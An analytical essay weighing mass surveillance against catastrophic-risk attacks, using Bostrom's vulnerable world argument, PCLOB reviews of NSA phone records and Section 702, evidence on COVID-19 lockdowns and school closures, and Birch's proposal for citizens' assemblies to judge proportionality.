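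Missed plotters are a bigger problem if a single attack could cause a catastrophe. If each of 300 plotters has a 1% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one gets through is 95%. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, the system could miss only about 1 in 30,000, and software that sensitive would usually flag more innocent people. Officials can count false alarms, but they couldn't confirm that the software misses so few plotters, because there are no past attacks of this kind to test it on.

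### Who would do it, and could anything else stop them?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. He bases this on the variety of human motives rather than on a count, arguing that somebody will choose almost any act. His examples are al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both groups tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

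Groups with political aims may respond to threats or negotiation, so the number of people whom nobody can deter could be far smaller. But if one attack is enough to devastate civilisation, the argument still holds even if the true figure is one in 100 million, because that would leave 82 such people. The lower figure does more to weaken the case for surveillance as a remedy, because it would mean a hundred times as many false alarms for each real attacker identified.

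Reducing the number of would-be attackers also helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the unknown number of successful attacks needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000 (spread evenly on a logarithmic scale). Halving the number of attackers then saves civilisation only if devastating it takes more than 5,000 attacks, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom reasons similarly and suggests a reduction in risk of 5% or 10%.

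The same reasoning also lowers the value of surveillance, though he does not apply it there. If surveillance stops 99% of the attackers, 100 remain, and civilisation survives only if destroying it takes more than 100 attacks. The probability of that is 50%, so surveillance would remove only about half of the risk.

Surveillance might also create attackers. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real attackers. Radicalisation would also have to increase the number of attackers a hundredfold to cancel out a system that stops 99% of them, but only double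 it to cancel out one that stops half.

Ćirković would add two measures to Bostrom's: programmes to draw people away from extremism, and a map of possible technologies that marks the dangerous ones. Governments could use the map to steer research away from these technologies before anyone invents them. However, attackers could also use it to find them, and Bostrom notes that studying a risk can increase it in this way.

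Another objection to the third step is that vaccines, protective equipment or stronger buildings might limit the damage. A defender can reply that an invention counts as a black ball only if such defences fail by default. That makes the step true by definition but leaves open whether anything so dangerous exists. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the answer depends partly on the surroundings. For example, whether a virus can start a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems already cope with it. He calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On that view, civilisation is extremely unlikely to reach a point where its end is nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. He observes that many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

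### Trading one catastrophe for another

A surveillance system that can stop every plotter can also be used to stop every dissident. The economist Bryan Caplan examines this danger in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a good deal of guesswork.

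Stalin and Mao stayed in power until they died, even while millions starved, but their successors relaxed the terror. Caplan thinks this was mainly because party officials could see how much richer and happier people were in freer countries. Under a single world government, officials would have no freer country to compare with their own.

Surveillance worries him less. He expects it to make dissent easier to root out but not to make totalitarian rule last longer, because the real threat to such a regime comes from officials who secretly doubt it. He thinks a technology that exposed private thoughts would be more dangerous. He was writing in 2008 and had in mind the two-way television sets in Orwell's *1984*. A tag that hears every conversation and sees every word its wearer types comes much closer to exposing private thoughts than those sets do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*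 (2025) adds that researchers are testing AI for lie detection, which could help a regime entrench itself. It also notes that better surveillance could expose coup plotters.

To compare the two dangers, let *p* be the probability, without monitoring, that attacks cause an existential catastrophe over some period. Let *r* be the share of that risk which monitoring removes, and let *t* be the amount by which monitoring raises the probability of permanent totalitarian rule over the same period. Ignoring the small chance of both, surveillance increases the total risk when

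*t* > *p* × *r*

The table assumes that monitoring removes half of the risk from attacks. The other figures are invented.

| Chance of catastrophe from attacks, without monitoring | Reduction from monitoring | Change in total risk if tyranny becomes 2 points likelier | Change if it becomes 20 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | +1.5 | +19.5 |
| 10% | 5 points | −3 | +15 |
| 50% | 25 points | −23 | −5 |

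The last column corresponds to a rise in the risk of tyranny from 5%, Caplan's estimate for the future in general, to 25%, his estimate for a world with one government. On those figures, monitoring that came with a world government would increase the total risk unless attacks had at least a 40% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the same very long period. Monitoring within separate countries might add far less to the risk of tyranny, but by the fifth step it would also give much less protection.

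The table also treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Caplan suggests that eternal totalitarian rule might be worse than extinction. Even if extinction is worse, many of the disasters Bostrom has in mind would leave most people alive and able to rebuild. If permanent tyranny is ten times as bad as such a disaster, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of tyranny cancels out a ten-point cut in the chance of the disaster.

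Totalitarian governments may also be worse at preventing other catastrophes, because officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan accepts that if humanity were doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. He doubts that people can recognise such a situation, since many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be less harmful than the radical cures for them.

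Bostrom makes two replies to this worry. One is that some increase in the risk of tyranny may be worth accepting, as in the cells of the table with a minus sign. The other is that *t* could be negative, because a careful system designed in calm times might take the place of a cruder one that frightened governments would otherwise build in a crisis. For example, if there were a 30% chance that governments would build the cruder system, and a 10% chance that it would then lead to permanent tyranny, the combined risk would be 3%. A careful system with a 2% risk would lower that by one percentage point. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that totalitarians could capture institutions that monitor dangerous technologies, but does not consider this particularly likely.

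Bostrom considers building such a system before anyone has drawn a black ball because there might not be time afterward. A blogger might explain how to turn a new discovery into a weapon, leaving governments only hours or days to react, while a monitoring system would take years to build. Governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries its own risks, since any later government could switch it on. It would also be hard to reconcile with the EU court's limits on data retention, since the threat would still be hypothetical.

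### Would a milder measure work as well?

Whether universal monitoring passes the necessity test depends on its aim. Nothing milder would let the state stop every possible black ball, but there are several alternatives for stopping the dangers people can already name.

The simplest alternative to mass surveillance is to control a scarce ingredient. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone who had the plutonium. International controls on plutonium therefore make it unnecessary to watch everyone who owns tools. In biology, Bostrom suggests background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of key equipment, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. These controls affect thousands of people instead of billions, but they would fail against a weapon made from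 common materials such as glass, metal and batteries.

In *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, Leong (2020) proposes watching everybody but ignoring everything except threats above a certain scale. A reader objects that governments would soon want to use the system against ordinary terrorism too, and that people would not trust the limits even if officials kept to them. The reader prefers records like those that American gun dealers must keep for at least 20 years. Leong answers that such records work tolerably well for guns but probably would not once one person could kill millions. This reply is good if a few failures would be unbearable, but by that standard a universal system that misses 1% of plotters is also inadequate.

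Monitoring wastewater is much less intrusive than mass surveillance. Laboratories test sewage for the genetic material of new pathogens. A sample from a treatment plant mixes the waste of thousands of people, so it identifies nobody, though a sample from a single house could. Monitoring can't stop an attack, but it gives early warning. If infections double every three days, starting the response two weeks earlier means dealing with about one twenty-fifth as many cases. In the basic comparison, early warning lowers the loss *L* rather than the probability *p*. Monitoring offers no protection against bombs, and less against a virus that spreads faster than anyone can respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology alone, because the defence would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction.

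Encryption can limit what investigators learn from a mass search. Suppose the police want to know which phones were near three robberies. Normally they would collect the full list of phones from each place and compare them. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford designed a way to compare the lists in encrypted form, so that the police learn only which numbers appear on all of them. A government could use the same technique to find somebody who had bought several ingredients of a weapon from different suppliers, without seeing anyone else's purchases. Wherever the encrypted search is practical, the ordinary one fails the necessity test, because it is more intrusive and no more effective. But the encrypted search works only when investigators know which combination to look for.

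For dangers that nobody can specify so exactly, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests AI monitors that would examine people's data, report only serious threats and have their memories of the rest wiped. Bostrom would also require permission from several independent bodies before such a system could operate. Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", with guarantees strong enough to both protect liberty and stop catastrophes. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight, since this leaves obvious improvements to make. But none of these designs prevents false alarms, and whoever controls the software may be able to change what it looks for.

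Universal monitoring, like the duty to screen DNA orders, should be credited only with the protection it adds to narrower measures. In the middle row of the table, attacks have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and monitoring halves that chance but makes tyranny two percentage points more likely. Compared with doing nothing, monitoring therefore lowers the total risk by three points. But suppose narrow controls could remove 40% of the risk from attacks without making tyranny more likely. Universal monitoring would then prevent only one further point of risk while adding two. If narrow controls could remove only 10%, monitoring would prevent four further points, and the total risk would be two points lower than with narrow controls alone.

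## What did past emergency measures achieve, and what did they cost?

From late 2001 until 2015, the United States ran a milder form of universal surveillance, collecting records of almost every phone call in the country. A board with access to secret files examined what the program had achieved. The COVID-19 lockdowns restricted many more people much more severely, and hundreds of studies have tried to measure their effects.

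### Phone records after September 2001

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting phone records weeks after the attacks of 11 September, under presidential orders that ran for 30 to 45 days at a time. From May 2006, a secret court authorised the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law Congress passed in October 2001. Phone companies handed over the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said.

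Analysts could search the records only for a number that an official reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. But they could then see everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with the second group. If each phone is in contact with 75 others, a single search reaches about 420,000 numbers.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a bipartisan agency that reviews counter-terrorism powers, investigated the telephone records programme after Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) found that the programme had "minimal value". The board could not identify a single threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, they had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San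 Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI might have found him without the records.

The records did give investigators leads on the contacts of known suspects, though these mostly duplicated what the FBI was already collecting. They also helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection, which saved investigators time. The board did not think this justified keeping everyone's calling history for five years. Such a history can reveal intimate details, and people who know it exists may avoid calling a journalist or a campaign group. The board found no deliberate abuse at the NSA but thought the danger of abuse was more than theoretical, given how American governments had misused personal information in the twentieth century.

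Three of the five members considered the programme unlawful and wanted to end it. The other two disagreed. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued against judging a preventive programme only by whether it has already stopped an attack.

In 2015 Congress replaced the NSA's bulk collection of phone records with a narrower programme, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA could request those within two steps of a suspect. According to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020), the board found that 15 intelligence reports had used these records by 2019 and that only two had given the FBI information it did not already have. After one, the FBI vetted someone and took no further action, and the other led to the programme's only significant investigation.

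PCLOB puts the cost at over $100 million in three years, or about $50 million for each report that contained information new to the FBI. The NSA also had repeated problems with inaccurate data and compliance, and suspended the programme in early 2019.

### A more useful programme and a weaker watchdog

The board took a much more favourable view of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a 2008 law that let the NSA and other agencies collect the emails and calls of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. In a second report in 2014, the same five members found that Section 702 had provided the first sign of terrorists or plots in about 30 of the cases they reviewed.

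Section 702 lets agencies read what people write, so it intrudes more on each person it reaches than collecting phone records does. But the agencies have to choose each foreign target individually, based on an expectation that the person has useful information. Americans' messages are collected when they communicate with a target, and the FBI can then search those messages for an American's name. The FBI has admitted misusing this power to look for people arrested in the racial-justice protests of 2020 and people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021.

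The latest assessment, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), is again favourable. The board's staff conclude that the country is safer with the programme. They report that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, drew on Section 702 information in 2025. That figure shows how much officials use the information, but not what they would have missed without it. The staff also say that searches for Americans' information helped to avert threats to lives and infrastructure, though the public version gives few details.

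| FBI searches for Americans' information | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Sensitive searches (such as for political, media or religious figures) | – | 227 | 839 |

Congress tightened the rules in 2024, and the staff think the fall in searches is partly a sign that the new rules work. But they worry that paperwork, audits and fear of punishment also deter agents from making searches they should make. Critics were more concerned about the rise in sensitive searches. In his office's *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, complains that the FBI would not explain why these had more than tripled. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* describes supporters and critics as unable to agree on what the numbers show.

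By the time of this assessment, the board had only one of its usual five members, and it needs three to conduct business. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), President Trump removed the three Democrats in 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in his first administration. The board had enough members to approve the start of the study in December 2024 but too few to vote on the findings.

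A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that Trump had fired two of the Democrats illegally. The judge wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they are supposed to oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). A federal appeals court suspended that ruling in July (D.C. Circuit, 2025), then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar case (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

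Full boards found Section 702 as a whole valuable in 2014 and 2023, so the case for it does not depend on the 2026 staff report. In 2023, however, a majority of the board wanted a judge to approve searches for Americans, and Williams dissented. The board's favourable view of these searches comes from staff working under Williams, the only remaining member.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance may continue for as long as existing court approvals last (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026 for one year. After that, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target. In November, supporters of the programme in both parties were trying to renew it before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless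 Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

### How many lives did lockdowns save?

Estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 restrictions in Europe in spring 2020 range from a few thousand to a few million.

The best-known high estimate comes from Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London, in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). They worked backwards from deaths in 11 countries to estimate how many people each patient infected, and how that number changed as governments introduced restrictions. They then calculated how many people would have died if the number had not changed. About 130,000 people had died in these countries by 4 May 2020, and they estimated that restrictions had prevented another 3.1 million deaths.

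In the model, infection rates changed only when a government acted. If people had already begun to stay at home out of fear, the model attributed the resulting fall in infections to the restrictions. For Sweden, which never locked down, it estimated that a ban on public events had nearly as much effect as lockdowns had elsewhere. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues (2020) showed that the data could not reliably separate the effects of measures introduced within days of each other.

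The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reached a very different result by combining studies that compared places with stricter and looser rules. In the first version of their meta-analysis, in January 2022, they estimated that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths in the spring of 2020 by 0.2%. In the version published as *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023), they raised the estimate to 3.2%, or about 6,000 lives saved in Europe and 4,000 in the United States. They compared the average lockdown with a policy that relied on recommendations.

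Epidemiologists criticised the choice of studies. Herby and colleagues left out epidemic models and studies of how early governments acted, and they counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, even a requirement to wear masks. One study got most of the weight in the 0.2% estimate because its own estimate was the most precise. Governments also tend to impose strict rules when infections are already rising fast, so a simple comparison can make those rules look useless even if they work.

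Herby and colleagues also excluded studies that use a synthetic control, which is a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to resemble one country before a policy changed. In *The lockdown effect* (2021), Benjamin Born, Alexander Dietrich and Gernot Müller used this method to estimate that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced Sweden's first-wave deaths by 38%. The estimate depends on how well the mixture represents Sweden, but it at least compares a lockdown with the precautions people took without one.

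Comparisons between whole countries can support either side of the debate over lockdowns. By the end of June 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than 500 people per million in Sweden, about 100 in Denmark and about 50 in Norway. Over the following two years Sweden did much better, and its excess mortality for the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe. New Zealand, which closed its border and locked down early, recorded 25 deaths in 2020, or 5 per million, while Britain recorded about 1,100 per million. But New Zealand is a remote island country that stopped the virus before it had spread widely. Its success shows what early elimination can do, but is weak evidence of what a lockdown would achieve in a country where many thousands of people are already infected.

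### Fear, law and the choice of comparison

Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if nobody changed their behaviour, 100,000 if people protected themselves voluntarily, and 60,000 under a lockdown. One researcher could say that the lockdown saved 440,000 lives, and another that it saved 40,000. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but only the second measures the effect of compulsion.

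Much of the fall in consumer activity during COVID-19 was voluntary. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses, and compared neighbouring areas that came under stay-at-home orders at different times. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. Asger Lau Andersen and colleagues (2020) found from bank records that spending fell by 29% in Denmark, which closed shops and restaurants, and by 25% in Sweden, which mostly did not.

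These findings lower the estimates of both the lives lockdowns saved and the economic damage they caused. If frightened customers would have avoided restaurants anyway, a closure order saves fewer lives than it seems to, but it also destroys less income. A critic who counts only the few lives saved by the law but blames it for the whole recession is using two different comparisons, as is a supporter who credits it with saving 3.1 million lives but attributes the recession to voluntary behavior.

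British figures show how much this matters. In the second quarter of 2020, output was about a fifth lower than before the pandemic, a loss of roughly £110 billion. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2020 that lockdowns and voluntary caution had contributed about equally to the worldwide fall in movement, so the table attributes half of the loss to legal restrictions. The table values each death averted at £2 million, roughly the figure British transport officials use. The last row assumes that legal restrictions reduced British deaths by 38%, the reduction Born and colleagues estimate for Sweden.

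| What the estimate compares | Deaths averted in spring 2020 | Value | Lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes in behaviour with none (Flaxman) | 470,000 in the UK | £940 billion | £110 billion |
| Lockdown with recommendations (Herby) | 1,700 in England and Wales | £3.4 billion | £55 billion |
| Lockdown with no lockdown (Born, applied to the UK) | 34,000 | £68 billion | £55 billion |

In the first row, the whole response was clearly worth its cost. It would still be worth it if each death counted for only a quarter as much, to reflect that most of the victims were old. The compulsory part was far from worth its cost in the second row and narrowly worth it in the third, where the same adjustment for age would reverse the result. So responding to the virus may have been well worth the cost while forcing people to stay at home was not.

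The effects of legal orders are hard to separate from those of voluntary changes in behaviour. People learn from a closure order that the danger is serious, and poorer workers can afford to stay at home when the government pays wages during a lockdown. Recommendations may also work less well in countries where people trust the authorities less than Swedes do.

### What children lost

The table leaves out lost schooling, which may have been the greatest harm. Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Per Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had fallen behind by about 35% of a school year. Pupils fell behind even in the Netherlands, where internet access was good and schools closed for only eight weeks. Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen (2021) compared Dutch tests from just before and after the closure and found that pupils had learned little or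 nothing at home, and that the losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had less education.

Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2020) estimated for the OECD that losing a third of a year's learning lowers a pupil's lifetime income by about 3%. Someone who would have earned £1 million would lose £30,000. If all of Britain's roughly ten million pupils lost that much, the total would be £300 billion before discounting, nearly three times the output lost in the spring of 2020. This forecast assumes pupils never catch up, but even a third of that loss would be £100 billion.

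Sweden kept its schools open for children under 16, and Anna Eva Hallin and colleagues (2022) found no fall in the reading scores of its younger primary pupils. But keeping schools open did spread the virus. Jonas Vlachos, Edvin Hertegård and Helena Svaleryd (2021) compared Swedish teachers at open lower-secondary schools with those who taught older pupils online. Teachers at the open schools were about twice as likely to test positive, and their pupils' parents were 17% more likely to test positive than parents of the older pupils. Keeping schools open therefore spared children the measurable harm of closures, at a modest added risk to most families and a larger one to teachers.

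### A week too late

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decisions described the response as "too little, too late" and February 2020 as a lost month. Britain locked down on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of first-wave deaths there.

That figure comes from a model and is smaller than simple arithmetic would suggest. If infections double every three or four days, a week's delay makes the epidemic about four times as large. The modelled figure is probably smaller because many people had already begun to stay at home when the government advised them to on 16 March.

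The inquiry found that the March lockdown saved lives and that ministers had no real choice by then. But it also found that they might have avoided a lockdown altogether by introducing milder measures sooner, such as isolating the sick and keeping people apart. Under the necessity test, a less restrictive alternative existed in February but was gone by late March. Sweden's commission of inquiry took a compatible view in 2022, concluding that the country had been right to rely mainly on advice but should have done more, and earlier.

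It is easier to see in hindsight that a government should have acted a week sooner. In early March officials did not know how far the virus had spread, and some advisers feared that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. The inquiry's strongest criticism is that ministers did not take steps that didn't require that knowledge, such as expanding testing in February.

### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

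The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government power works like a ratchet. It grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but remains greater than it would have been without the crisis. New agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts, courts have approved powers they would once have rejected, and the public has got used to those powers. During the Second World War, for example, the number of Americans who paid income tax rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and employers began to deduct the tax from wages. Both changes remained in place after the war.

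This thesis is hard to test, because government might have grown anyway. Americans wanted pensions and highways in peacetime too. The thesis is more convincing for particular powers whose emergency origins and later history are on record.

The history of the Patriot Act supports Higgs's argument. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended Section 215, including twice, by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's count, while the NSA was using it to collect phone records, although the public could not have inferred such a programme from the text. For more than four years of this period, from January 2008 to August 2012, the board had no members. Its first full-time chairman took office a week before the Snowden stories began.

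Powers also spread to new purposes. The Patriot Act allowed police to search a home and tell the owner only later. In 2013, officials reported about 11,000 requests to use this power, of which 51 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it added the international drug trade to the permitted purposes.

Some powers did end, including Section 215, which lapsed in March 2020 and which Congress has not revived. The government did not give it up willingly. FCW reported that a year after the NSA had suspended the phone-records programme, the administration was still asking for permanent authority to run it, although leaders of both parties wanted to end it. Section 702 has also lapsed, but its powers may continue by other means. Six days before it expired, according to the Congressional Research Service, two senior senators urged the administration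 to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

Most COVID-19 powers ended much faster. England dropped its last domestic restrictions in February 2022, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired a month later. The United States ended its public-health emergency in May 2023. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 American states that had gone further and permanently weakened the powers of health officials. Those states may be less able to respond to a worse disease.

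The exceptions mostly affected people with little political influence, or restricted the government rather than the public. American border officials used a public-health order to expel migrants about 2.8 million times, continuing until May 2023, long after restaurants and stadiums had reopened. Hungary's government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine in May 2022, a week before its COVID-19 emergency was due to end, and so continued to rule by decree. Singapore had promised to use its contact-tracing data only against the virus, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could also obtain it. It then limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime.

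Lockdowns hurt nearly everyone every day, so voters wanted them to end, whereas hardly anybody noticed that the NSA had their phone records. If this is why lockdowns ended sooner than the NSA's collection of those records, the powers most likely to outlast an emergency are those that work in secret or burden a minority. Such powers are common among measures against rare catastrophes.

### Learning from catastrophes that have not happened

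Brand's objection to the phone-records verdict is stronger for rarer dangers. The second programme cost about $33 million a year, so it would be worth the money if it stopped one attack as costly as the London bombings of 2005 (about $5 billion) every 150 years. Even a programme that stopped such attacks twice as often would have a 96% chance of stopping none in three years, so the second programme's lack of successes proves very little.

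The board had better evidence, because it also looked at the steps needed to stop an attack. Investigators would first have to learn something new from the records, and they hardly ever did. Officials can test measures meant to guard against unprecedented catastrophes in the same way, without waiting for a catastrophe. In 2023, for instance, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA, and 36 shipped them, which showed that screening was weak.

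The pandemic evidence is harder to apply to other catastrophic risks. People protected themselves from COVID-19 because they could see hospitals filling up. They cannot take precautions against a plot they have not heard of or an AI system that fails without warning, so there may be little voluntary caution for a law to duplicate. The low estimates of what compulsion achieved are therefore a poor guide to such dangers, and so are the high estimates, because they describe a disease that was already spreading.

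Acting early can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose testing and isolation at the first sign of an outbreak cost £1 billion and would make a £55 billion lockdown unnecessary. The government should then respond to every alarm that has more than a 1-in-55 chance of being real. But this approach works only if the government can stop when an alarm proves false. Health officials can see within weeks that an outbreak has died out, but no agency can show that nobody is still planning a terrorist attack, which is partly why the NSA collected phone records for 14 years.

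## Who should judge proportionality, and by what procedure?

In Britain in March 2020, a few ministers, advised by a few scientists, decided whether the alarm over Covid-19 justified restrictions, and for how long. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* criticises the government for often sidelining even the cabinet. Birch would give ordinary citizens a formal part in such decisions. He has three reasons for not leaving them to a cost-benefit analysis.

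### Why not calculate the answer?

His first reason is that the probabilities are often too uncertain. Early in the pandemic, British advisers modelled a "reasonable worst-case scenario" but gave it no probability, because they thought they had too little data. Officials could have pressed them for personal estimates, but with so little evidence these would mostly have reflected what the advisers already believed. Break-even analysis partly answers this objection, but it doesn't help when credible estimates lie on both sides of the break-even probability.

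People also differ reasonably in their attitudes to risk. Some would choose four years of healthy life for certain over a coin toss for ten years or nothing. A standard analysis favours the coin toss because it gives five years on average. If a million people each tossed their own coin, the country could count on getting close to that average. It can't do so in a pandemic, where everyone's outcome depends largely on the same events. An analyst can allow for dislike of risk, but somebody must first decide whose attitudes count, and whether to ignore those of the most timid and the most reckless.

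Birch doubts that any unit can properly compare a child's lost schooling with an old person's life. A count of healthy years leaves out the possible injustice of making children sacrifice so much for their elders. Some of his colleagues at the London School of Economics favour a broader unit based on well-being. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch replies that deciding what belongs in the unit is itself a value judgement. He warns of a "tyranny of expert values". When epidemiologists told the British government that a strategy with school closures was "the only viable strategy at the current time", they implicitly weighed children's education against intensive-care beds. He would not leave that choice to professional ethicists either.

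Citizens who vote on school closures also lack a common unit for comparing the two harms. But a vote lets everyone see who made the choice, and the people who made it resemble those who must live with it.

### What experts answer and what citizens decide

Birch's four PARC tests resemble the steps that courts follow, but he divides each into a factual question and a question of values.

| Test | Experts explain | Citizens decide |
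|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Which rights the measure would suspend, and what other harm it would do | Whether a lawful measure still departs too far from shared values |
| Adequacy | How much each option would lower the risk, and how sure they are | How much risk is acceptable |
| Reasonable necessity | How the harms and costs of the adequate options compare | Whether they could justify those harms to the people who would suffer them |
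| Consistency | How the state has treated similar risks, and what new risks the measure creates | Whether to break with past practice or think again about the measure |

The European Commission takes consistency to mean agreement with earlier policies. Birch would let citizens break with precedent if they can explain why. He is more concerned about measures that work against each other, as when the British government subsidised restaurant meals in the summer of 2020 while preparing for a second wave of infections.

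Experts would state their confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" and use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. British officials already have such a vocabulary, in which "remote chance" covers anything up to about 5%. Birch thinks 5% is too high for that phrase. For catastrophes, a bigger problem is that the phrase covers both a danger of 1 in 20 and one of 1 in a million, so an assembly on engineered pandemics would need numerical probabilities.

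A greater weakness is that none of the four tests directly compares the total burden with the total benefit. Citizens choose the acceptable level of risk at the second test, before they compare the burdens of different measures at the third. If they choose a very low level, it could justify even a ruinous measure, as it could under the courts' necessity test. The consistency test would rule out the measure only if it created a comparably serious danger. Citizens should therefore be free to revisit the second test once they know what burdens their choice would impose.

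### Six days, or one

Birch would keep about 6,000 randomly chosen people on standby, selected to resemble the population and replaced after about a year. When monitoring detected a threat such as a new virus, organisers would call 150 to 300 of them to an online assembly. The members would first vote on whether there is "an urgent and credible threat of grave harm". If they said yes, they or a second assembly would apply the tests to a shortlist of policies and then meet regularly, perhaps every week, to review what the government was doing.

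In the full version, the public and interested groups comment on the shortlist before the assembly meets. Assembly members spend the first day hearing from experts and the people affected, then a day on each test, and the sixth day on their final recommendations. In an emergency, they might have to do all this in one day. They hear the evidence together, discuss it in groups of 10 to 25, and reassemble to vote.

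The assembly's size is a compromise, since 1,000 people would represent the country better but could not hold one discussion. If 55% of the public would support a measure after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 150 would still have about a 10% chance of giving it less than half the votes, compared with about 4% for an assembly of 300. Small minorities are harder to represent, since a random 150 people have a 22% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Birch would let the assembly invite extra members from groups that a measure affects unusually badly. Adding one such member to each of ten discussion groups would give the minority about 6% of the votes instead of 1%.

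### Borders and schools

Birch applies the tests to two pandemic measures, without claiming to know how an assembly would have voted. He starts with the strict border closures of Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan. The right to enter one's own country is not absolute, although the UN Human Rights Committee doubts that a state could often have good reason to deny it. The closures could therefore pass the first test. They might only have postponed an epidemic, so to be adequate they had to come with preparations such as more testing and hospital capacity. As for consistency, a closed border can cause food shortages in a country that imports much of its food.

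The remaining test is necessity. The closures seem to have kept the virus out in the early months, but it is less clear that they helped once it was spreading inside a country. Australia also capped the number of people who could return, because it had a limited number of rooms in quarantine hotels. Whether it could have let some of them isolate at home depends on how much one trusts people to stay there and how many lapses are tolerable. Applying the tests shows that this is the point in dispute but does not resolve it.

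Schools are a harder case. In March 2020 British advisers expected closures to lower the reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) by 10% to 20%, but could not say whether this would bring it below 1, the point at which an epidemic starts to shrink. By late January 2021, with schools closed again, they put the number between 0.7 and 1.1 and thought reopening would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. Birch concludes that even a partial reopening would have made the response inadequate. But if the number was 0.9 and a partial reopening multiplied it by 1.1, it would have risen only to 0.99, and the epidemic would still have shrunk, though barely. Birch's own division leaves questions of acceptable risk, including whether to take that chance, to citizens.

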